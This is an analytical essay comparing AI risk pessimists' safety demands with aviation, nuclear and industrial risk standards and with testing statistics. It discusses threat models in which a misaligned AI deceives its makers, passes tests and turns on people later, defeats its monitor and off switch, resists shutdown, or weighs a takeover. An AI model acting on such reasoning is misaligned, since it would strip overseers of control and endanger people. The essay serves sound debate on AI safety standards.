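# Do AI risk pessimists demand zero failure, or only a credible safety argument?

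## The charge of an impossible standard, and what aircraft and reactors have to show

Superintelligence usually means an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Some researchers think that success with present methods would probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Their opponents call them "doomers"; "pessimists" is more neutral. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California.

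Pessimists and their critics mostly argue about forecasts: how fast AI will improve, what goals it will have, and who will be able to stop it. They also argue about what a company should have to show before it goes ahead, and whether anyone could show it. Critics suspect that no one could, and that pessimists have set a standard that no technology has ever met.

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this complaint in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023). He opposed both a petition for a six-month moratorium and Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. Hanson argued that the AIs of the day were too weak to do harm, and that people knew hardly anything about how future ones would work or what they would do. He preferred to wait until the problems were easier to see, but wrote that "AI 'doomers' want stronger guarantees now."

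In that sentence, Hanson objects to the timing of the demand at least as much as to its strength. He did not write that pessimists want zero risk. The harsher charge is that they hold to a zero-failure standard, under which every possible route to catastrophe must be closed before anyone builds or uses the system.

Many pessimists call this charge a straw man. They say they want an understanding of the systems, or just better odds than near-certain death. Writers at MIRI deny that they want proof.

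Hanson sees little need to ask AI firms for anything in advance. In his Quillette essay, he expects many firms to supply many competing AIs, and change to be rapid but mostly gradual. A firm whose AI misbehaves bears most of the damage, so it has reason to test and monitor. Where outsiders might suffer more than the firm, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. The worst failures he foresees in this scenario resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a company's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

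Pessimists think that AI failures will at some point become too large to recover from. They speak of a "first critical try", the first time an AI runs that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if its aims were wrong, so that nobody could correct the error afterwards. Liability and insurance can't help in that case, because they work after the event and need functioning courts. Carlsmith makes a related objection in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, arguing that Hanson too readily assumes legal and social incentives will still bind once AIs hold most of the hard power. Hanson would answer that innovation has rarely come in single, decisive advances. So the two sides disagree about whether learning by trial and error will remain possible, even before either has named a tolerable level of risk.

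"Guarantee" is too vague a word to settle any of this. Four questions make a safety standard specific enough to compare with another:

- How much risk does it tolerate? The tolerated risk is the probability of catastrophe that the standard accepts, per year, per flight hour or per attempt.
- What counts as evidence? Test results are one candidate. An analysis of the design, a record of past use and a mathematical proof are others.
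- Which failures must the argument deal with? This is its coverage, which may extend to known failures, to everything on an agreed list, or to anything conceivable.
- Who decides whether the answer is good enough?

A zero-failure standard gives extreme answers to the first and third questions. A demand for a credible safety argument is milder. It requires reasons and evidence that would justify an informed outsider in believing that the risk is below a stated level. In industries that can kill many people at once, such an argument often takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This definition doesn't require zero risk, but it does require whoever wants to run the system to make the argument.

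### What a British regulator tolerates

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety in Great Britain, set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE would not usually press for further action. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them from time to time.

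HSE puts rough numbers on the boundaries. The "broadly acceptable" region covers individual risks of death up to 1 in a million per year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, a figure taken from HSE's earlier document on nuclear power stations, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed to a risk because society as a whole benefits. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its decisions about nuclear risk on the same framework.

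HSE admits that these limits are loose. It says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better and because public concern often settles the matter first. In construction, the death rate for workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Domestic gas killed roughly one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, which is below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still stepped up enforcement, because some of the dead were tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. It describes the numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense.

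HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that judgment.

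These criteria were not meant for extinction, and they fit it poorly. An event that kills everyone gives each person a risk of death equal to the probability of the event, so the individual limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. If the Canvey Island criterion is extended so that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths, 160 million times the original fifty, becomes 1 in 800 billion per year. The two readings of one regulator's handbook differ by a factor of 80 million. HSE warns that the second criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and neither figure is anybody's policy for AI. But a critic who says that pessimists should accept "the normal standard" has to choose one, and that choice almost entirely determines how strict the standard is.

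HSE also says that cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only test, in part because society finds some risks unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", when the consequences are too extreme. It will consider a ban where a hazard is so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work in practice. Such bans are rare, but one example is 2-naphthylamine, which was banned without anyone having to prove that every factory using it would kill someone. It is a potent carcinogen that vaporises so readily that employers could hardly keep workers from breathing it.

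HSE's practice fits poorly with Hanson's advice to wait. It calls for stricter measures when uncertainty is greater, and stricter still if the harm would be irreversible or fall on future generations. When its staff cannot estimate a risk, they construct credible scenarios, up to the worst possible one, and base regulation on those. They do not treat a lack of evidence for a risk as proof that there is none, though they accept that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may suggest it. Hanson could cite the same document on a different point, since HSE warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which the call for more information becomes an excuse for never deciding.

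The cost of refusing matters too. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a typical resident would face a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 limit it applies to the public in general. It is stricter about new housing because turning down houses nobody has built is relatively cheap, while making an existing neighbourhood safer is expensive. Nobody has built superintelligence either, but Hanson, who expects enormous wealth from AI, and the pessimists will not agree on whether refusing it would be cheap.

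The operator makes the safety argument and the regulator judges it. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* sets out what staff should expect in an operator's demonstration when an activity is too unusual to have established good practice, or when it could cause a disaster, as at petrochemical and nuclear plants. Under HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025), inspectors then decide whether the safety case has shown that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The legal test comes from *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a dispute over a road in a coal mine. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures necessary to eliminate it. This test allows some risk to remain when removing it would cost far too much.

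### Aircraft: one in a billion, and no single failure

Aviation is stricter, and its rules come closest to what critics accuse pessimists of wanting. The guidance for systems on large airliners is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. It ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm that would follow:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted average probability per flight hour |
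| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The regulatory term for the last row is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody should expect the failure to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

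The billion has a less exact origin than one might guess. In the 1960s British officials were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million hours as the target for all system faults together. Checking the combined total for every hazard turned out to be onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

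10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The tolerated risk is thus small but not zero. If an aircraft type had a hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its fleet would be expected to have five catastrophes in 50 million flight hours. The FAA says these values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and it keeps them because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Nobody could cite such a record for a first critical try.

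In addition to the one-in-a-billion limit, designers must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. This is a true worst-case demand, and aircraft makers have been meeting it for decades.

Aircraft engineers can meet this standard because the list of failures they must consider is long but finite. They go through the aircraft's functions one by one and ask what would happen if each were lost or went wrong, then work upward from the components and downward from the feared outcomes. The FAA lets applicants leave out a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur, but they may not use probabilities to make that case. Bursting engine rotors fall under other rules. For some evacuation equipment, where too many factors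 are involved to calculate a probability, the agency prescribes design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Engineers must consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the definition of these events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

That last exclusion matters a good deal for the comparison with AI, because pessimists worry about a system that might look for a combination of faults that would cause a disaster. An airliner's hydraulic pump does not do that, and aviation's list of failures was not written for such systems.

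The aviation definition of a single failure covers any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent. If two flight computers fail together because they run the same faulty program, that counts as one failure. If an AI had a monitor, a human overseer and an off switch, and its wrong aims led it to work to defeat all three, that would also be a single failure. The designers would have to show that it was not catastrophic. A pessimist could ask for this without going beyond what an aircraft regulator already asks. Whether anyone could show it depends on listing the ways an AI's aims can go wrong, and there is no agreed list.

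### What testing can establish

Hanson grants in Quillette that AIs might behave strangely in unusual situations and "act deceptively when they can get away with it". He replies that people do the same, which is why we test them in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. This is a fair reply, but how far it holds depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

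(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with a rate as high as 0.3%. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, HSE's outer limit for the public, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

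That is laborious but possible for software that runs quickly. One aircraft, though, would have to fly day and night for about 340,000 years to log three billion hours without a failure. Even one billion hours, the average wait for one failure at the permitted rate, would take it 114,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying in parallel would still need about 340 years to log three billion hours.

Bayesian statistics doesn't help much on its own. If a tester starts with no view about the failure rate, treats every value as equally likely, and then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is one half. Any higher probability has to come from what the tester already knew about the system.

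Researchers on software reliability reached the same conclusion long before the present argument about AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at the level life-critical software needs, because doing so would take an impractical amount of testing. They found the same problem with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults. Their conclusion also covers fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will not all fail together. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification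 are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, even though the standard says elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions in which the system will run. Running 30,000 slight variations on one test therefore does not amount to 30,000 trials. The second condition is harder to meet for AI, because evidence about a weak or confined system has to hold for a stronger and freer one. This problem is known as transfer, and more trials of the weak system do not solve it. Hanson's tests for deception do not fit the formula either, because they are deliberate attempts to provoke a failure. Such attempts can reveal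 more than random sampling, but a run of unsuccessful ones does not put a bound on the failure rate in use.

So how does anyone certify an airliner? Mostly by reasoning about its design and testing the pieces of that reasoning. The FAA gives an example with two failures, one of which can lie undetected, such as a backup that has quietly stopped working. Let the probability that the backup is dead at a given moment be 1 in 1,000, and let the main component fail once in a million flight hours. If the two are independent, the rate at which both are gone is

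10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This evidence takes far less than 340,000 years to collect. By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free checks support the first number and 3 million failure-free hours support the second, and a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year collect those hours in twelve months. Multiplying the two numbers gives the one-in-a-billion figure, but only if the failures really are independent. Independence is a claim about the design, for example that the two systems have separate power supplies and wiring, and that no shared pipe could leak on both. Engineers examine the aircraft zone by zone for anything that could disable both at once. If they have missed something, the one-in-a-billion figure is unfounded, however good the component data.

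Design errors, including software errors, do not fit this scheme, because they do not occur at random, as bearing failures do, and every copy of a program contains the same ones. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, since nobody can determine all the states they can enter. It instead asks for "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the code, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The aim is adequate confidence, not certainty, that the errors are gone. The agency also does not rely on calculation alone. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough.

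These methods work only if the machine's design allows them. Johnson and Butler, also of NASA Langley, argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers must plan for the safety argument when they design the system. Formal verification is tractable only if the system suits formal methods, and reliability analysis only if the reliability model has few interacting components whose failures affect one another in simple ways. Developers of large neural networks do not work under those constraints. Training sets billions of internal numbers, and engineers generally cannot isolate a part whose failure would leave the others unharmed. A developer can run 30,000 trials on such a network, but to multiply small probabilities together, as aircraft engineers do, the developer would need independent safeguards around it and a reason to believe that the network could not defeat them all at once.

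## How much risk Yudkowsky and Soares say they would accept

Yudkowsky says he would accept a very large risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, he writes that he would take a powerful AGI that completed one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The essay lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Much of the list is about alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that people could safely let it pursue. He calls alignment lethally difficult even without asking for proof, an exact match with human values, or absolute certainty that the AI won't kill everyone.

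That figure is for a single attempt, and it is 5,000 times HSE's yearly risk limit for a member of the public. The attempt could also kill up to a billion people and still count as a success.

Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making an AI "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", and that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk to below 5% with only slightly more effort. He doesn't mind what method they use, as long as there is "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI will not kill literally everyone. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

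Yudkowsky also thinks the problem can be solved. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most of them used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a function that just replaces negative numbers with zero, which works much better. Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical try while they are still using the equivalent of sigmoids.

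Yudkowsky's 50% offer applies only to an AI that performs a "pivotal" task, meaning one that stops everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. The difficulty is making one machine both very powerful and moderately safe. Making a weak AI safe is easy by comparison. A sponge is safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

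The condition also explains why Yudkowsky would accept such odds. In 2022 he thought that people could not simply decide against building AGI, because the chips were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing the algorithms. If the alternative is near-certain death, a coin toss improves the odds of survival. But if governments could enforce a ban that left a 20% risk of catastrophe (an illustrative figure), the same coin toss would more than double the danger. Yudkowsky now calls for a worldwide ban, so it would be a mistake to quote the 2022 figure as the risk he would accept if a ban were available.

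Rob Bensinger of MIRI compares AI risk to air travel in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If your family were about to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, you would stop them. If it were the only plane leaving a war zone, you might let them board, but you would be desperate to find something better. A pessimist can therefore consistently accept a 50% risk in one situation and refuse a 10% risk in another. But this means that the risk someone says they would accept tells us little unless they also say what will happen if nobody takes it.

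### Why they do not ask for proof

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, their answer to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" begins with "No."

They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. A mathematical proof applies to a description of a thing, and the description may be wrong. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. Suppose someone proves, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. If the program writes rapidly enough to cells 1 and 3, on either side, the electromagnetic disturbance changes cell 2 anyway. The mathematics was correct, but real transistors differ from the ones in the proof.

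Yudkowsky and Soares use the example only to show that a proof can fail in hardware, but it also suggests when a failure is likely. Ordinary programs have little reason to repeatedly access the memory cells next to a protected one, so the difference between the diagram and the physical chip may do no harm until an attacker looks for it. A superintelligence with wrong aims could be such an attacker.

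Even if it were possible to prove a superintelligence safe, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that doing so would be worthwhile. "We approve of society taking justified risks," they write. The resources for Chapter 12, *I Don't Want to Be Alarmist*, include the related question of whether people must take some risk if such a proof will never be possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint is about the size of the danger. If AI were a car, they would be saying, "This car is careening toward a cliff," rather than telling the driver to pull over because of faulty seatbelts and airbags. Whether passengers would drive on with faulty seatbelts depends on how much risk they tolerate, since the trip will probably go well, but cautious and reckless passengers alike would want to brake for a cliff.

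The case therefore depends on the forecast, which several reviewers disputed. The forecast, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in his *Book Review*, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Kraus (2025) titled his objection *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment under Bensinger's post, put the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1% to 40%.

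All of MacAskill's range lies below 50%. If he is right, the present course already meets the limit that Yudkowsky named in 2022, leaving aside the pivotal task. MacAskill still calls the current situation crazy and wants to try nearly everything that might help, including ways to slow AI down once it starts to speed up its own development. Going by their stated positions, he tolerates less risk than Yudkowsky, whom he criticises. Other pessimists are stricter than Yudkowsky, and one commenter on the same page wrote of "a comfortable 0.1%".

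### What even odds would demand of the machine

A loose limit on the total risk can still require great reliability on each occasion. The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky or Soares. Suppose that an AI meets 1,000 occasions on which an error would kill everyone, that it errs with probability *q* on each, and that the occasions are independent. People survive all of them with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For at least a 50% chance of survival,

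(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.5, so *q* ≤ 1 − 0.5^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0007.

The AI can therefore err on at most about 0.07% of occasions, or one in 1,400. For a 95% chance of survival, the limit is about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 4,300 trials without a failure to support the first limit and about 58,000 to support the second.

Now suppose that all 1,000 occasions depend on one property, such as whether the AI's aims are compatible with human survival. If they are, it passes every time. If they aren't, it fails as soon as failing suits it. There is nothing left to multiply, and the chance of survival is just the chance that the property holds. Between these extremes, survival might depend on a handful of separate properties:

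| Chance of survival | 1,000 independent occasions: highest error rate on each | Ten independent properties: chance that each must hold | One property: chance that it must hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.07% | 93.3% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.005% | 99.5% | 95% |

The evidence for the last column is harder to get, even though the column looks far easier to satisfy. A thousand successes no longer count as a thousand separate observations, because a single fact about the AI produces them all. An AI with the wrong aims might also behave well in every test and turn on people only when it expected to win.

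Most of *AGI Ruin* fits the single-property reading. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful AI needs an alignment property that carries over from safe training to dangerous use. He expects that an AI won't weigh a real option of overthrowing its makers until it is strong enough to succeed. He also expects that a sharp gain in ability will break many of the conditions for safety at about the same time, so these failures would not be independent.

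His remark about 5% also supports this reading. With 1,000 independent occasions, going from a 50% risk to a 5% risk means cutting the error rate by a factor of 13.5, while going from 99.9% to 50% takes only a factor of 10. If the AI started out making a fatal error on one occasion in ten, its makers would have to cut that rate by a factor of 144 to reach a 50% risk, and then by another factor of 13.5 to reach 5%. That second cut would take more than "slightly more effort". The remark makes more sense if there is one hard thing to understand, and whoever understands it gets nearly all the occasions right at once.

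Some of what Yudkowsky writes sounds more like the table's ten properties than like one. He says people must get "a bunch of key stuff" right on the first try, with no authority to tell them which stuff is key. He compares a working AGI to a nuclear core, whose operators must actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. He also guesses that around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it has become able to deceive its makers. Even so, 93% or 99.5% confidence in each of ten properties is far less demanding than aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. The demand is strict mainly because people would need that confidence about a machine that nobody had yet run at full strength.

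### Whether any flaw in the aims is fatal

The single property could itself be very hard to achieve. If humans could survive only if an AI's aims were flawless, a developer would need near-perfection to have any chance, and the generous 50% allowance would make no practical difference. MacAskill raised this problem in his review of the book. According to Bensinger, MacAskill argued that today's AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. He also suggested that a superhuman AI with the wrong aims might still be safe if it disliked risk, since it might prefer a deal with humans to attempting a takeover.

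Two of the book's defenders gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz wrote in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that imperfect alignment in a superhuman AI is catastrophic misalignment, and that this is "the entire thesis of the book". Bensinger, however, agreed with MacAskill that "alignment doesn't need to be perfect". In a footnote, he quoted the 2022 passage in which Yudkowsky says he is not demanding proof, but left out its 50% and 5% figures.

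Bensinger's explanation is that AIs find new and better options over time, so an aim that matches what people want among the options available in training may lead to something else among options that nobody foresaw. He also passes on a private comment in which Yudkowsky says that current technology is too poor to produce a near miss. Yudkowsky expects an AI whose aims look roughly right in training and lead somewhere very different outside it, rather than one that cares about love, life and happiness but not about music. On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI's aims will be far from what people want, and they don't need to claim that a small error would be fatal. Mowshowitz's version does need that claim. *IABIED Book Review* likewise says they think the target is tiny and fragile, though its passage on how losing a single value could ruin the future comes from *Value is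 Fragile*, a much older essay by Yudkowsky.

Carlsmith makes the most careful form of the objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He grants that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless by human standards. But he thinks developers should build an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power, rather than one meant to run the future. He argues that such an AI could be safe even with quite alien motives, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes some inhuman mistakes.

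Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in *AGI Ruin*, between an AI that wants exactly what people would want, so that they can safely leave it alone, and a "corrigible" AI, which doesn't share all their aims but still lets them correct it or switch it off. He thinks the corrigible kind is less hopeless, so he doesn't think survival requires an AI with perfect aims. But he thinks corrigibility is out of reach too, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. He compares training an AI to accept correction with training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The training may work on the problems it covers, but it will very probably fail on new ones.

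Carlsmith finds a gap in the step from flawed aims to takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always gain a little from more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that a little gain is enough only if taking over costs the AI almost nothing. A simple inequality, which is not his, makes the point easier to see. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success, *G* its gain if it succeeds, *F* its loss if it fails, and *R* the strength of its objection to the act itself. It attempts a takeover only if

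*pG* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *R*.

If *p* is close to 1 and the AI can find a route it doesn't object to, the right-hand side is almost zero, so any gain is enough and a single unsatisfied drive is fatal. At *p* = 0.5, however, *G* must exceed *F* + 2*R*, so an AI with a modest flaw in its aims may well stay obedient.

Bensinger replies that leaving humans in charge is also risky for an AI, since humans might build a rival that is less afraid of risk. That increases what the AI would gain from taking over. He adds that an AI that makes promises while weak will have no incentive to keep them once it can win. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power. He mainly places his hopes in AIs of intermediate ability, which might help people make the next generation safe.

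The objection succeeds for those intermediate AIs, because their aims can be flawed without killing anyone. But a small flaw may be deadly in a superintelligence that can take over almost at will. Its makers must get almost as much right to keep the risk to 50% as to keep it to 5%.

A tolerance as high as 50% also changes who has to prove what. Someone who accepts only a one-in-a-million risk can object to an AI just by pointing out that nobody understands it, but someone who would accept 50% has to show that it will probably go wrong, which ignorance alone doesn't show. *IABIED Book Review* defends Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence by comparing the problem to a lottery, where people who have no idea which number will come up can still be almost sure that their own ticket will lose. The comparison works if training is about as unlikely to produce acceptable aims as a ticket is to win. Carlsmith's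 argument about instruction-following is, in effect, that training is far more likely to produce acceptable aims than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

MacAskill asked Bensinger how anyone could be so confident that all the present work on alignment, even with help from AIs, would be insufficient. A commenter replied by asking why anyone should be confident that it would be sufficient. That is a fair question from someone who wants a risk of only 0.1%, but an AI could meet Yudkowsky's 2022 limit even if people were far from confident that it was safe.

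## What MIRI's authors would count as a reason to trust an AI

Even someone who would accept a 50% chance of disaster needs a reason to believe the odds are that good. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think tests on weaker AIs can provide that reason. They want people to understand an AI before building it, but they have given different answers at different times about how much understanding would be enough.

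In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky described the kind of argument he trusts through a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and that misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Someone who fed it random inputs at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one anyway. A long run of tests without failures shows that failures are rare among randomly chosen inputs, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

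Many programmers respond by imagining attacks and blocking them, which Coral calls "ordinary paranoia". They worry that someone will steal the file of passwords, so they encrypt it. Then someone might steal the key, so they hide it. Coral asks why they don't use seven keys in seven places. That would add little protection, because an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly will probably get all seven, which an aircraft engineer would count as a single failure.

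Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two values. The system's security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash has an unknown flaw, but she wants one main defence that she expects to work rather than several weak ones.

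She therefore doesn't want a list of every possible attack, which is what the ordinary paranoid tries to write. She wants a short argument whose assumptions are plain enough to check. Her example has two: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (roughly, that the attacker faces 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities), and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. She then breaks the trillion down into a delay of one second between guesses, an attack lasting less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. The numbers do fit:

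300,000 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses.

Coral doesn't calculate the remaining risk, but a trillion guesses among 2⁵⁰ possibilities have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of success. So her model of a good safety argument leaves a risk that is small but far from zero, and she says that removing an assumption doesn't make anyone absolutely secure.

She is stricter about the range of cases a design must cover. Yudkowsky steps out of the dialogue to describe a conversation about an AI that improves itself overnight. The other person thought very fast improvement was unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess. They should make the system measure its own progress and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer approves. The design then has to be safe at every possible speed, but a single mechanism meets this seemingly extreme demand without anyone having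 to check each speed separately. He grants that the mechanism might fail for some other reason.

Critics looking for a zero-failure standard would find better evidence in another remark in the same passage. Yudkowsky says that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found anything. This rules out any design that relies on barriers to stop an AI that is looking for ways to harm its makers, however good the barriers are.

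It is also fair to ask why lessons from computer security should apply to AI. Security engineers know that attackers exist, but the two sides dispute whether an AI will act like one. Coral answers that malice isn't essential, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes will push a system into states that its designers never considered. That seems right, but it doesn't show that those states will be harmful. To show that, Yudkowsky still needs his forecast about an AI's aims.

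Coral doesn't apply this standard to everything. In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), she says that if software destroys nothing important when it fails, it's usually better to fix the bugs as they turn up, because security takes a lot of work. She says OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, can't do a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does because its developers couldn't review that much code carefully enough. For a new kind of system, she would add 50% to the development time or two years, whichever is less, and she calls this estimate very optimistic.

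### Soares's three obstacles

Soares thinks AI used to be a science. Early researchers tried to understand how minds work and failed, and their successors found they could build powerful systems without that understanding. He would like AI to become a science again, but sees three obstacles.

Understanding an AI also helps people make it more powerful. Soares expects that people who could see how a language model computes its answers would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling the mess might let researchers direct the AI, but it would also make the AI faster and more accurate, and he guesses that the first big gains in ability would come before the first big gains in alignment. If so, research into how AIs work could bring the danger closer while companies are still racing. Critics reply that a developer may need only some broad facts about what training produces to make a network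 behave well in new situations, whereas rewriting the network as a more efficient machine takes detailed knowledge of its parts.

Another obstacle is that institutions can't tell real solutions from false ones. If governments halted the race and had to decide who could continue, Soares expects one applicant to report that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI has not yet learned to deceive people, and a third to propose having AIs inform on each other. He doesn't think officials could judge such claims without a mature science behind them. They would have to keep refusing nearly every proposal, despite the applicants' money and status, without being able to name the missing insight. In the second MIRI dialogue, Coral borrows a similar example from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, in which executives who lack taste in design can't make up for it by hiring designers, because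 they can't tell which designers have it.

This obstacle makes the demand for understanding harder to defend as a standard. HSE can leave the safety argument to the operator because its inspectors can judge it. An official who can't say what is missing can't tell an applicant what to provide, and the applicant could reasonably complain that the standard is undefined, which is worse than being too high.

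Soares describes what progress would look like. Researchers would write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before. They would predict strange failures before anyone observed them. Several teams with such successes would have competing theories of how AIs will change as they grow, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus about who should get a licence to go further. Soares isn't thrilled about trusting a bureaucracy with this, but thinks a civilisation could perhaps survive it. The predictions are the most useful part for an outsider, because an official can check whether a network fails as predicted without understanding how it works.

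Soares's remaining obstacle is that, even if the science existed, people would at some point have to rely on the theory in conditions where nobody had tested it. He compares this to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the temptation is different from that of commanding a real army. Researchers might try to fool an AI into believing that it could take over, but they would need the theory to judge whether the imitation was good enough.

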